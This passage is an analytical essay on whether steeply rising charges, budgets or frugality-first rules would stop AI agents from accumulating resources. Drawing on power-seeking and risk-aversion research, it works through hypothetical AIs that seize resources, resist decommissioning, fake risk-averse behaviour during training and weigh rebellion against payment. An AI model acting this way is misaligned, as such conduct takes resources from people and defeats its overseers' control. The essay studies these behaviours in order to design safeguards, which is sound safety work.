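# Steeply rising and absolute-priority charges on AI resource use: do they deter acquisition?

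## What is a resource charge, and why make one stronger than a fixed price?

A resource charge lowers an AI agent's reward according to the resources it uses or holds, such as electricity, money, computing time or raw materials. An agent here is any AI system that chooses actions to score well on some objective, such as a program that runs a warehouse or a language model that works through a coding job using a cloud account. The charge is meant to penalize the agent for gathering more than its task needs. Some designers just want smaller electricity bills, while others worry that capable systems will accumulate money, hardware and influence that people would rather keep.

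The task reward is what the agent earns for doing its job, before any charge. Write $R(x)$ for the task reward that the agent can get with $x$ units of a resource, and $C(x)$ for the charge on those units. The agent then maximises

$$R(x) - C(x).$$

The simplest charge sets one price for every unit. Two stronger options are a charge that rises steeply with each additional unit and a rule that ranks frugality above everything else, including the task. Whether either would limit acquisition where a flat price fails depends a good deal on why an agent would gather resources.

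### Why resources help with almost any goal

Money helps with most goals, even though few goals mention it. Philosophers call this instrumental value, meaning value as a means to an agent's goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea using the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step between states and collects a reward in each. They measured a state's power roughly as the best result the agent could reach from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

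Suppose each option open to the agent has a worth drawn at random between 0 and 1. With one option, the agent gets 1/2 on average. With two, it takes the better one and gets 2/3 on average, and with $n$ options it gets $n/(n+1)$. An extra option never lowers this average, because the agent can ignore it. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

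Extra options are certain not to lower an agent's prospects only if they are free, and acquiring real resources takes time and energy and may provoke people. If an agent had to buy its options before learning what each was worth, a second option would add 1/6 to its prospects and a third only 1/12. At a price of 1/10 each, it would buy the second but not the third. How much an agent will gather therefore depends on what the next unit adds and what it costs, including any charge, and can't be inferred from the general usefulness of resources alone.

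Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the earlier theorems depend on fairly specific assumptions about rewards and environments, and rebuilds the argument with decision trees and a randomly drawn utility function over final outcomes. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power serves a wide range of goals, but the claim often predicts little, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. For example, whether a warehouse full of copper gives an agent more power than a year of computing time depends on what the agent is trying to do. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This matters for charges because a flat price and a rising one also differ most for very large holdings.

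Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a stronger objection by separating three claims that are often made together. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue those things. The third, which the catastrophic scenarios require, is that agents will pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad grants that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In his view, the leading arguments do not establish the third claim.

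This criticism leaves the case for a resource charge mostly intact, and in one way helps it. If agents hold back because other concerns outweigh the gain, a charge gives one such concern to an agent that may lack the rest. The case also requires only an agent that takes more than its job requires, not a catastrophe. Thorstad discusses a small example, in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad regards this as a fault of very simple systems that models trained on vast amounts of text are unlikely to share. That may be true, but the agent had come to treat keys as a goal rather than a means, and a charge on keys would weigh against that habit whether or not larger models share it.

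A conditional claim survives the criticism. Extra resources could become instrumentally valuable to a system that has no final interest in them, depending on the system and its constraints. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes much the same claim. A charge on resource use is one such constraint.

### Acquiring, holding and using

"Resource use" runs together three things that a designer might want to limit. An agent acquires a resource when it gains control of it, holds it for as long as that control lasts, and uses it when it spends or consumes it. The three fit together like entries in a stock ledger:

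$$\text{held at the end} = \text{held at the start} + \text{acquired} - \text{used}.$$

Suppose an agent buys 100 batteries in January, stores them all year and drains five. A charge on use would apply to five batteries, a charge on acquisition to 100, and a charge on holding to more than 1,100 battery-months.

These three charges are very different for the same conduct, and each leaves a gap. The charge on use does not cover the stockpile, which gives the agent its options and therefore its power in the sense of Turner and colleagues. The charge on acquisition does not cover whatever the agent controlled from the start, and once incurred, it gives the agent no reason to return the batteries. A charge on holding barely registers fast turnover, because an agent that buys a thousand batteries and drains them within the hour holds almost nothing on average. All three can fail to cover a resource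 whose owner has agreed, or been persuaded by the agent, to use it on the agent's behalf.

Every charge therefore depends on a meter, something that measures the quantity $x$. The meter determines which resources count, whose use counts, and over what period. The formulas below use whatever value the meter gives and cannot correct errors in it.

### The streetlamp controller

An early proposal for a rising charge came up in an argument about streetlamps, in the comments under an interview on the discussion site LessWrong. The interview was part of a series in which Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, asked researchers about the risks of AI. The series ran from 2011 to 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*), and this interview was an early one, from around 2011 or 2012.

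One commenter suggested that AI systems with narrow, bounded goals would be safe. Another replied that narrow goals do not imply limited influence. For example, a controller told to keep a street corner at a constant level of illumination might act against the sun. The first commenter, speaking as an engineer, answered that nobody would specify a constant level. Engineers would ask for a broad, serviceable band, and the controller might then build streetlamps that also provide shade, but it would be unlikely to act against the sun. A third participant thought the band changed nothing. A sufficiently capable controller would still notice that people might decommission it or waste energy it would later need for lighting, so it would remove them. It would then secure the rest of the universe, as a source of both threats and supplies, and keep the corner lit at the lower end of the acceptable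 band for a trillion years.

The engineer's answer was a design. Give the controller the utility function

$$F(\text{light at the detectors}) - G(\text{resources used}).$$

$F$ is the task reward, which is level across the good part of the band and falls smoothly on either side. It probably accounts for ways the several light detectors could fail or get covered. It accumulates for only five years because the owners expect to review the system by then. $G$ is the resource charge. It is convex, so each further unit adds a larger charge than the one before. It might rise smoothly, or it might jump at some level of use that the designers consider far above reasonable.

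The engineer acknowledged that such a controller would still resist premature decommissioning and consider the threat of asteroids. But considering a threat also uses resources, so the controller would stop once it no longer expected to find a countermeasure worth the resources. It might even reject a plan that was certain to work, if the plan used more resources than the lighting it would protect over the remaining years was worth. Another commenter compared this to people who want a tasty meal. Becoming dictator of the Earth would improve their chances of eating one every day, but they don't try because there are much easier ways to get one.

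(The engineer called this kind of design a satisficer, which usually means an agent that stops at "good enough". Strictly speaking the controller is a maximiser. It looks for the very best value of $F - G$, and any modesty in its behaviour has to come from the shapes of the two curves.)

The design quickly drew objections. One participant liked the idea of a resource budget but admitted to having no definition of "resources". The engineer conceded that the controller must price resources correctly and that the pricing might be open to tampering. Another commenter thought the design would work where the achievable light varies little and resources are expensive, but trusted it less under more uncertainty, imagining a controller that buys a generator to bring its own costs to zero. The engineer replied that $G$ should count everything directed towards the goal, not just power drawn from the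 utility company, so the controller would still be charged for spending money it made on the stock market. However, it could still accumulate that money without being charged.

### Five kinds of charge and a stopping rule

The kinds differ mostly in the marginal charge, which is the extra charge for one more unit. In the table, $p$, $k$ and $B$ are positive numbers that the designer picks.

| Kind | Rule | What the curve looks like |
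|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, or linear charge | $C(x) = px$ | A straight line from zero; the marginal charge is $p$ at every level of use |
| Convex charge | For example $C(x) = kx^2$ | Almost flat at first, then steeper and steeper; the marginal charge is $2kx$ |
| Budget | Maximise $R(x)$ subject to $x \le B$ | Zero up to $B$, then a vertical wall |
| Frugality first | Prefer $x$ to $x'$ if $x < x'$; if $x = x'$, prefer the higher $R$ | A fixed-price line tipped up until it stands vertical |
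| Task first | Prefer the higher $R$; if $R$ ties, prefer the lower $x$ | A fixed-price line so close to flat that it only breaks ties |

The last two are cases of lexical priority, a ranking in which the lower-ranked goal counts only between options that tie on the higher-ranked one. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only among words that share the first. Strictly, neither case has a charge curve, since nothing is subtracted; the tilted lines illustrate how they behave when the agent has a finite list of options. For the streetlamp, the engineer first said "resource budget", then corrected it to increasing marginal cost. Within a budget, the agent maximises its task reward without any charge for resources, whereas a convex charge penalises even the first few units slightly but never forbids the next one.

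For the kinds that subtract a charge, one rule gives the agent's best level of use. Keep taking units for as long as the next one adds more to the task reward than it adds to the charge, and stop when the two are equal:

$$R'(x) = C'(x).$$

The left side is the marginal benefit and the right side is the marginal charge. The rule is reliable when each additional unit is worth less than the last and the marginal charge holds steady or rises. It can mislead when resources come in lumps. Half a generator is worthless, so an agent that stopped at the first unprofitable part would never build one. The agent has to compare whole bundles instead.

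Suppose the streetlamp controller can buy backup batteries. The first is worth 10 to it because it covers the most likely power cuts. The second is worth 9, the third 8, and so on, until the eleventh is worth nothing. At a fixed price of 4.5, the controller buys six, because the sixth is worth 5 and the seventh only 4. Under the convex charge $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, the batteries cost 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, and it buys five, because the sixth would cost 5.5 and is worth only 5. With a budget of three batteries, it buys three. Task first leads it to buy all ten that add anything, and frugality first leads it to buy none.

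In that example the fixed price works tolerably well only because additional batteries are worth less and less. If there were no five-year limit and every additional battery provided another night of light, worth 10, a price of 4.5 would leave a net gain of 5.5 on each one, and the controller would take every battery available. Raising the price would change nothing until it passed 10, when the controller would take none. No fixed price makes this controller take a moderate number of batteries, and the designer must know what a battery is worth to the agent to tell whether a given price will lead it to take all or none. Under a charge of $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ for $x$ batteries, the tenth battery adds 9.5 to the charge and the eleventh adds 10.5, so the controller stops at ten however many are available.

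The streetlamp as first proposed is a less extreme case. Its task reward is at most about 18,260, or 10 a night for five years, so the controller never gains by running up charges larger than that. Even a fixed price of 4.5 per battery therefore limits it to about 4,000 batteries. But if the designers set the price a thousand times too low, the limit rises to about four million. A fixed price is therefore weakest where the task reward has no maximum, or where the designers have a poor idea of how that maximum compares with the price they chose.

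## Does a steeply rising charge cap acquisition?

Under a charge of $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, the streetlamp controller stopped at ten batteries because each was worth 10 to it. If each were worth 1,000, it would stop at 1,000 batteries under the same charge. A rising charge does cap acquisition in cases like this, where a constant charge per battery would lead the agent to take everything or nothing. But the cap rises with the value of each battery to the agent, and how far it rises depends on how steeply the charge increases.

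### How far the cap moves

Suppose every unit of a resource is worth $b$ to an agent, however many it already has, and the charge on $x$ units is $kx^p$. Here $p$ is an exponent greater than 1, and no longer a price. The agent maximises

$$bx - kx^p.$$

Each further unit adds $b$ to the task reward and about $kpx^{p-1}$ to the charge. The agent stops where the two are equal:

$$b = kpx^{p-1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \left(\frac{b}{kp}\right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

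Set $k = 1$ and let $b$ rise from 20 to 2,000. If the charge is the square of use, the agent goes from taking 10 units to taking 1,000. If it is the fourth power, the agent goes from about 1.7 units to 7.9. An exponential charge, $e^x - 1$, has a marginal charge of $e^x$, so the agent stops at $x = \ln b$, which goes from about 3.0 to 7.6. At higher stakes the three charges give very different caps:

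| Value of each unit, $b$ | Units taken under $x^2$ | Units taken under $x^4$ | Units taken under $e^x - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 2 million | 1 million | 79 | 14.5 |
| 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 7,900 | 28.3 |

The exponent $1/(p-1)$ determines how fast the cap rises with the stakes. With $p = 2$ it is 1, so the cap rises in proportion to the stakes. With $p = 4$ it is 1/3, and a hundredfold rise in the stakes raises the cap less than fivefold. With $p = 1.5$ it is 2, and the same rise multiplies the cap by ten thousand. A convex charge can therefore still let the cap rise faster than the stakes. As $p$ falls towards 1, the charge approaches a fixed price and the agent's behaviour approaches all or nothing. Under the exponential charge, each hundredfold rise in the stakes adds the same 4.6 units to the cap.

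Designers control only some of the factors that determine $b$. Even if they leave the reward formula alone for years, the agent could discover a better use for each unit, or someone could connect the agent to a larger job.

The same insensitivity is a drawback of the steeper charges in a real emergency, which enters the formula as a larger $b$, just as an inflated reward does. Suppose the controller runs a hospital's backup power, and a storm makes each battery a hundred times as valuable as usual. If the charge rises with the square of use, the controller would buy a hundred times as many batteries, which may be what the hospital needs. If the charge rises with the fourth power, it would buy less than five times as many.

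Convex charges also hold up better than a fixed price when the designers set the charge too low. With the five-year streetlamp, a fixed price set a thousand times too low let the controller take up to a thousand times as many batteries before the charge used up its whole task reward. Under $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ that limit rises only from about 190 batteries to about 6,000. For $x^4$ the same mistake moves the limit from about 12 to 65, and for $e^x - 1$ from about 10 to 17. These are outer limits, and the controller would often stop well short of them. (Designers still have to choose the coefficient $k$, and a charge strong enough to survive a bad guess may leave the agent idle.)

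### Barriers and budgets

For a cap that stays put, designers can use a charge that goes to infinity at some limit $X$. In optimisation this is called a barrier. A simple one is

$$C(x) = \frac{x}{X - x}.$$

Halfway to the limit the charge is 1, at 90% of the limit it is 9, and at 99% it is 99. The marginal charge is $X/(X-x)^2$, and setting it equal to $b$ gives

$$x = X - \sqrt{X/b}.$$

With a limit of 10 units, the agent takes more as each unit becomes worth more, but it never reaches the limit. It takes 9.29 units when each is worth 20 and 9.93 when each is worth 2,000. When each is worth 2 trillion, it stops about two millionths of a unit short of 10.

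When the stakes are high, a budget of 10 gives nearly the same result as the barrier, since the agent takes all 10 units. If each unit is worth only 0.4, the agent takes five units under the barrier but still takes 10 under the budget, because a budget gives it no reason to leave any unused.

That thrift can cause trouble when the agent can't control its use exactly. If a plan has even a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the limit, its expected charge is infinite, and it ranks below any option with no such chance. If every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of reaching the limit, then every expected charge is infinite and the formula can't rank the options. A programmer would probably fix this by truncating the charge at a large number, such as a million. But then an agent past the limit can take more at no extra charge. If each unit is worth 20 to the agent, it would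 gain by taking everything once a little over 50,000 units were available. Truncating any convex charge has the same effect, because the charge stops rising at the truncation point.

A budget avoids this problem if the agent cannot exceed it, as with a prepaid account that has no overdraft. The budget then limits the agent only if the agent does not get a second account, or if the meter would count both.

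### Value that grows faster than the charge

So far, each unit has been worth the same to the agent. If each unit is instead worth more than the last, the charge must rise fast enough to outweigh that increasing value. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (Yass, 2024) describes an agent whose utility doubles with each additional unit of resources. Yass suggests this might happen in a system that has learned to tamper with its own reward, because each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number it can store.

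Suppose such an agent has a utility of $2^x$ and faces a charge of $x^4$, which looked severe in the table above. At two units the charge is already 16 and the utility only 4. The two are equal at 16 units, at 65,536. At 17 units the utility is 131,072 and the charge 83,521, and the gap keeps widening after that. An agent with access to 16 units or fewer would therefore take one at most, but an agent with access to 17 or more would take them all. An agent that considered only one unit at a time would never get past the early losses, so the protection depends partly on the agent planning badly.

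An exponential charge would cap this agent's acquisition, since $e$ is about 2.72 and the charge eventually outgrows any utility that only doubles with each unit. The same charge would fail if the agent's utility tripled with each unit. For any charge formula that stays finite, some utility function grows faster. A barrier or a budget still caps acquisition, provided the resources below the limit have only finite value.

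It is unclear how likely such agents are. Yass gives a general reason to expect diminishing returns instead: an agent does the most valuable things first, so later resources go to less valuable ones. But people who train AI systems may want to offset this by rewarding small late improvements more heavily, and Yass leaves the question open. One commenter added that an agent of the doubling kind would rarely get rich, because it would accept nearly any gamble for a little more and almost always end up with nothing.

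Milder versions are easier to imagine. Shares in a company may be worth little to an agent until it holds a majority, and with it control of the company. If control is worth 10,000 and the charge is the square of the percentage held, buying 51% incurs a charge of 2,601 and is well worth it. Tarsney finds that power-seeking is easiest to predict near absolute power, which is worrying here because the last few units may also be worth the most in those cases.

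A cap can also be too high to matter. When each unit is worth 2,000 to the agent, the charge $x^2$ stops it at 1,000 units. If only 600 exist, the agent takes them all, because the marginal charge on the last one is about 1,200, still less than the unit is worth. The charge is convex throughout, but it would limit acquisition only if more than 1,000 units existed.

### When power itself is costly to gain

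An economic model by Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, turns on this last problem. It starts from a "jungle economy", an idea of the economists Piccione and Rubinstein in which nobody trades and the stronger simply take from the weaker. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and a person of strength $s$ holds resources $f(s)$. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts with no strength and no resources. Raising its strength to $y$ costs it $c(y)$ in resources, where $c$ is convex, and it can then take everything from everyone weaker. It chooses $y$ to maximise what it has left for paperclips:

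$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

Gans's Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which leads the AI to choose full strength and take everything. The first is that $f(s) > c'(s)$ at every strength, so the next person in line always holds more than it costs to overpower them. The second is that $f'(s) \le c''(s)$ everywhere and $f(1) > c'(1)$, so the AI's margin never grows as it gets stronger and is still positive when it reaches the strongest person. The margin must then be positive at every strength, which makes the second condition a special case of the first, but one that requires comparing gain and cost only at the top.

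If $f(s) = 2$, so that everyone holds the same amount, and $c(s) = ks^2/2$, the marginal cost of strength is $ks$. An AI at strength $y$ keeps gaining strength as long as $2 > ky$. If $k$ is below 2, it reaches full strength and takes everything. If $k$ is above 2, it stops at strength $2/k$. With $k = 1$, it takes all 2 units of the world's resources and spends half a unit doing so. With $k = 4$, it stops at strength 1/2, takes 1 unit and spends half of it on power. The cost is convex in both cases, and whether the AI stops depends only on the size of the cost relative to people's holdings.

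In Gans's model, nobody imposes a charge on the AI. Learning to persuade, outbid or overpower people uses up the same resources the AI wants for paperclips. How much the AI values paperclips therefore doesn't affect the strength it chooses. Even if each paperclip were worth a thousand times more to it, it would still want as many units of resources left over as possible, so it would choose the same strength. Under an imposed charge, the value does matter. Suppose $k = 1$ and the designers subtract a further $\tfrac{3}{2}y^2$ from the AI's reward. The AI stops at half strength if a unit of resources is worth 1 to it, but the same charge no longer stops it at all if a unit is worth 3.

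An AI that pays in resources can also run out of them. Suppose the strong hold most of the wealth, with $f(s) = 6s^2$, and let $k = 3$. The total is still 2 units, and conquering everyone would cost 1.5, so the AI would gain half a unit by taking everything. Neither of Gans's conditions holds here, which shows that they are sufficient but not necessary. But Gans also requires the AI to pay for each step from what it has already taken. The total cost exceeds the total takings until the AI reaches strength 3/4, so an AI that starts with nothing can't begin. A loan of one-eighth of a unit, a sixteenth of the world's resources, would cover the shortfall. An imposed charge doesn't create this obstacle, because it reduces the agent's score and not its resources. The agent can take on a large charge early to get a larger reward later.

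The designers can't set $k$ in Gans's model, and better technology might lower it. Gans's reassurance rests instead on the assumption that an AI can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specialises in accumulating it. The second AI would be stronger and would take the first one's resources, so the first would leave it off. Gans accepts that this reasoning fails for a single AI that can improve itself and still keep its original goal, and that case seems to me the one to worry about.

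### How a convex charge discourages gambles

A convex charge can also make an agent avoid risk. The agent that values each unit at 20 and faces a charge of $x^2$ has a net payoff, the task reward minus the charge, of $20x - x^2$. Given a choice between four units for certain and a coin flip between ten units and none, it takes the four, even though the coin flip gives five units on average. Four units give a net payoff of $80 - 16 = 64$. Ten units give $200 - 100 = 100$, so the coin flip has an expected net payoff of only 50.

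The net payoff here is concave, meaning each further unit adds less than the one before. Economists call an agent with such a payoff risk-averse, because it will accept fewer units on average to avoid a gamble. The net payoff also never exceeds 100, so no prize is worth more than 100 to this agent. Four sure units therefore beat any gamble with less than a 64% chance of success, however large the prize.

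The agent's caution depends on the stakes, as the cap does. If each unit is worth 2,000, the sure four units give 7,984 and the coin flip gives 9,950 on average, so the agent gambles. If the task reward curves upwards more sharply than the charge, as it does for the doubling agent, the net payoff isn't concave and the caution disappears.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose building this caution into the agent itself. They would train AIs to treat extra resources as worth less and less, aiming for the utility function

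$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a sure \$40 has a utility of 0.330 and a coin flip for \$100 has 0.316, so the AI takes the \$40. Multiplying the whole function by a hundred changes none of its choices, so this kind of caution doesn't fade when someone scales up the reward.

Their aim is to make it affordable to pay a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) not to rebel. Suppose the AI thinks rebelling would give it a 50% chance of winning the universe. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if it trusted them completely. With the utility function above, winning the universe is worth at most 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. An offer of about \$394 is then enough if the AI thinks there is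 only a 51% chance that people will honour the deal, and about \$81 is enough if it thinks the chance is 90%.

This works only if the utility function is bounded. Otherwise, as Thornley and MacAskill point out, some prize would be large enough to justify rebellion, however unlikely it was to succeed. They also concede that the method fails for an AI that is more confident of winning than of getting paid. No payment can then be large enough, because its utility has the same upper bound as the prize's.

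More risk aversion can lead an AI to steal when it would otherwise cooperate. Suppose an AI could steal \$10 with 99% certainty or cooperate for a 51% chance of \$394. It would cooperate with risk aversion of $\alpha = 0.01$, but steal if $\alpha$ were above roughly 0.07. A charge on the square of use also does little to discourage small thefts, because the marginal charge on the first units is close to zero.

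A risk-averse AI still prefers more resources to fewer, which Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge as a concern. Their function flattens but never declines, so an AI offered a million dollars with no risk and no conditions would accept. Risk aversion therefore discourages only risky ways of acquiring resources. Under $20x - x^2$, by contrast, the agent would refuse an eleventh unit because it would be worse off with it.

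Even a fixed charge per dollar would cap such an AI, though. If the charge were 0.0001 utility per dollar, the AI would stop at about \$460. If the charge were ten thousand times lower, it would stop at about \$1,380. These caps are as stable as those the exponential charge gave an agent that valued every unit equally, because both calculations contain an exponential, and it doesn't matter much whether it is in the charge or in the agent's values.

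### Would trained risk aversion hold at high stakes?

Many current models seem to start out close to risk-neutral, which means they judge a gamble by its average payout. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a smaller number for certain. The sure amount at which OpenAI's full-size models were indifferent rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Newer models often calculated the average and paid little attention to the stakes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 much more so, to the point of often refusing. These answers to questions about lotteries may not predict what a model does with a real cloud account. Still, they make the assumption that every unit is worth the same seem less artificial.

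Training can change these attitudes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to make risk-averse choices when little was at stake, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Afterwards it did so about 70% of the time with the best methods, which included ordinary training on worked examples, and 39% with the weakest. Even at 70%, an AI would not be safe if it gambled on takeover in the remaining cases. The researchers found similar effects in other small models, but judged that the trait did not yet carry over "consistently enough to serve as a reliable failsafe".

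Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, took a different approach with four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as it would with that description in its prompt. The two Google Gemma models came close to matching their prompted behavior. The two Qwen models improved much less on average, although their best versions did very well when the researchers changed the question format. As side effects of the training, the larger Gemma model turned down good bets near the point where it should have been indifferent, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward. The models' expressed interest in acquiring wealth barely changed, which is consistent with the point that risk aversion doesn't reduce the desire for safe gains.

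None of these experiments involved a system that could actually seize much, and low-stakes choices can't settle what such a system would do. Suppose training produced an AI with the utility function

$$1 - e^{-0.01w} + 0.000001w$$

instead of the intended one. Below \$1,000 the extra term adds at most 0.001, and hardly any test would detect it. At \$10 million it adds 10, and a coin flip for that sum beats any modest payment. This AI would pass as risk-averse throughout training and gamble when the prize was large enough. A more capable AI might also recognise the training for what it was and fake the desired choices, a possibility that Thornley and MacAskill take seriously. They are cautiously optimistic all the same, because trainers can easily tell which choice to reward, the target function is simple, and a rough approximation would give some protection.

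A convex charge has the same weakness if designers apply it only during training. The formula $x^4$ is steep at a million units, but an agent that has never used more than three units has learned how the charge behaves only over that range. Its designers have to hope that it expects the charge to keep getting steeper beyond three units rather than continue in a straight line.

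## Does giving frugality absolute priority cap acquisition?

Under a convex charge, an agent that values resources more will take more of them. A rule that puts frugality first removes this effect, because the agent considers the task only when two options tie on resource use. Multiplying the task reward by a million would not change its choice. The rule therefore caps acquisition at the smallest use that any available option allows. But the agent may do nothing useful, and its designers have to train it to follow a ranking that a single reward often cannot express.

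### Three plans and a price

Suppose an agent has three plans for a job:

| Plan | Units used | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 90 |

Under frugality first, the agent picks A, which uses the fewest resources and achieves nothing. With a budget of 10 units, the agent can't choose C, so it picks B. Under task first, which ranks value ahead of resource use, the agent picks C, and would still pick it if C used a million units or were worth only 50.01, so this ordering doesn't cap acquisition. It does prevent pure waste, because the agent chooses the plan that uses less when two plans give the same result, but such ties never come up if every extra unit helps a little.

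A fixed price can lead the agent to choose any of the three plans. At a price of $p$ per unit, plans A, B and C score $-p$, $50 - 2p$ and $90 - 100p$ respectively. The agent chooses C at prices below about 0.41, B from there up to 50, and A above 50. For these plans, any price above 50 leads to the same choice as frugality first.

Now add plan D, which uses 1.001 units and has a value of 40. Frugality first still picks A. At a price of 51, though, the agent switches to D, because the extra thousandth of a unit adds only about 0.05 to the charge. For A to win, the price has to exceed $40 / 0.001 = 40{,}000$. If D used 1.000001 units, the price would have to exceed 40 million. In general, it must exceed

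$$\frac{\text{extra value}}{\text{extra use}}$$

for every plan that uses more than the most frugal one. No finite price suffices when the differences in use can be arbitrarily small and the extra value doesn't shrink with them. (If an extra unit never adds more than 50, pro rata, then any price above 50 works, however finely the meter reads.)

Plan D also makes frugality first look silly. Few owners would give up 40 in value to save a thousandth of a unit, and if the meter is accurate only to a hundredth, the agent's choice between A and D depends on measurement error. Rounding the meter's readings to whole units fixes this, because A and D then tie on resource use and the agent picks D for its higher value.

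When resource use is uncertain, rounding it to whole units doesn't ensure that a finite price leads to the same choices as absolute priority. Suppose plan A is worth nothing and uses exactly one unit, while another plan is worth 40 and uses one unit, with a one-in-a-million chance of needing a second. That plan's expected use is 1.000001 units, so an agent that ranks plans by expected use will choose A. A fixed price would have to exceed 40 million per unit to produce the same choice.

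If use and value both vary continuously, no single score can reproduce the ranking, however elaborate its formula. At each level of use, a result worth 1 must score higher than a result worth 0, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of use can't overlap, because every result at a more frugal level must outscore every result at a less frugal one. Each gap contains a fraction, so each level of use would need a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because all the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are too many levels of use between 1 and 2 to number that way. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) makes the related geometric point that a continuous score would have to give the second goal an infinitely small weight relative to the first.

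### What the agent gives up: Continuity

Standard decision theory rules out such rankings by assumption. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of choice under risk in the 1940s, considered an agent choosing between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. They asked four things of its preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if it finds them equally good.
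- Transitivity: if it likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then it likes P at least as much as R.
- Independence: if someone mixes the same third lottery into both P and Q, in the same proportion, the agent's preference between them stays the same.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

Continuity makes it possible to measure preferences with a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is at 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly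 when it chooses as if maximising the expected value of one such number.

The frugality-first rule satisfies the first three axioms but breaks the fourth. Let P use one unit and be worth 40, let Q use one unit and be worth 0, and let R use two units and be worth 50. The agent prefers P to Q and Q to R. In a mixture of P and R, any chance of R raises expected use above one unit, which makes the mixture worse than Q. With no chance of R, the agent has P, which is better than Q. So no probability of R makes the agent indifferent between the mixture and Q.

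In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains without Continuity. Preferences that satisfy the other three axioms correspond to a ranked list, or vector, of utilities:

$$(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_K).$$

The agent compares lotteries by the expected value of $u_1$. If they tie, it compares them by $u_2$, and so on. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) explain in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* that an agent facing $n$ possible outcomes never needs more than $n - 1$ levels, because the $n$ probabilities add up to 1 and so only $n - 1$ of them can vary freely. With infinitely many outcomes, it may need infinitely many levels unless one adds a further axiom. A frugality-first agent needs only two levels, with $u_1$ as minus the units used and $u_2$ as the value.

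Hausner's theorem also implies that adding a fixed charge per unit to a frugality-first rule has no effect on the agent's choices. The designers could replace $u_2$ with the value minus five times the units used, and the agent would choose the same options, because it uses $u_2$ to compare options only when their expected use is equal.

Frugality can also come first if a designer ranks plans by the probability of exceeding 10 units, and only then by value. Blume and colleagues describe a similar rule, from work by the economist John Chipman, for an investor who first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth among equally safe investments. Plans A, B and D are all certain to stay within 10 units, so they tie on the first criterion, and the agent picks B. When use is certain, this rule gives the same choice as a budget of 10, but it differs from most budgets when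 there is some chance of an overrun.

### Ranking by the probability of safety

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, develop this kind of ranking for agents that act step by step. Their "Safety First" axiom singles out one outcome, $o^\dagger$, as infinitely bad. For any lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero, the agent strictly prefers $q$ to a mixture that gives $o^\dagger$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $p$ otherwise:

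$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1 - \varepsilon)\, p \prec q.$$

The barrier charge had the same effect on any plan that might reach its limit. Among safe outcomes, the agent behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent provably ranks any two lotteries by their probability of safety, and considers value only if those probabilities are equal.

Suppose an agent gives absolute priority to avoiding an unsafe outcome, defined as using more than 10 units. If plan A has no chance of exceeding that limit and plan B has a one-in-a-million chance, the agent picks A, even if B is worth 50 billion. Such an agent may also go to extreme lengths to remove tiny risks of exceeding the limit.

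To extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events, they add an axiom called Memorylessness. It requires that past events leave the agent's ranking of possible futures unchanged, except for events after which nothing matters any more. Let $s$ be the probability that the rest of a run stays safe and $v$ its value. Putting a safe event with reward $r$ in front of it changes the pair to

$$(s,\; s\,r + \gamma v),$$

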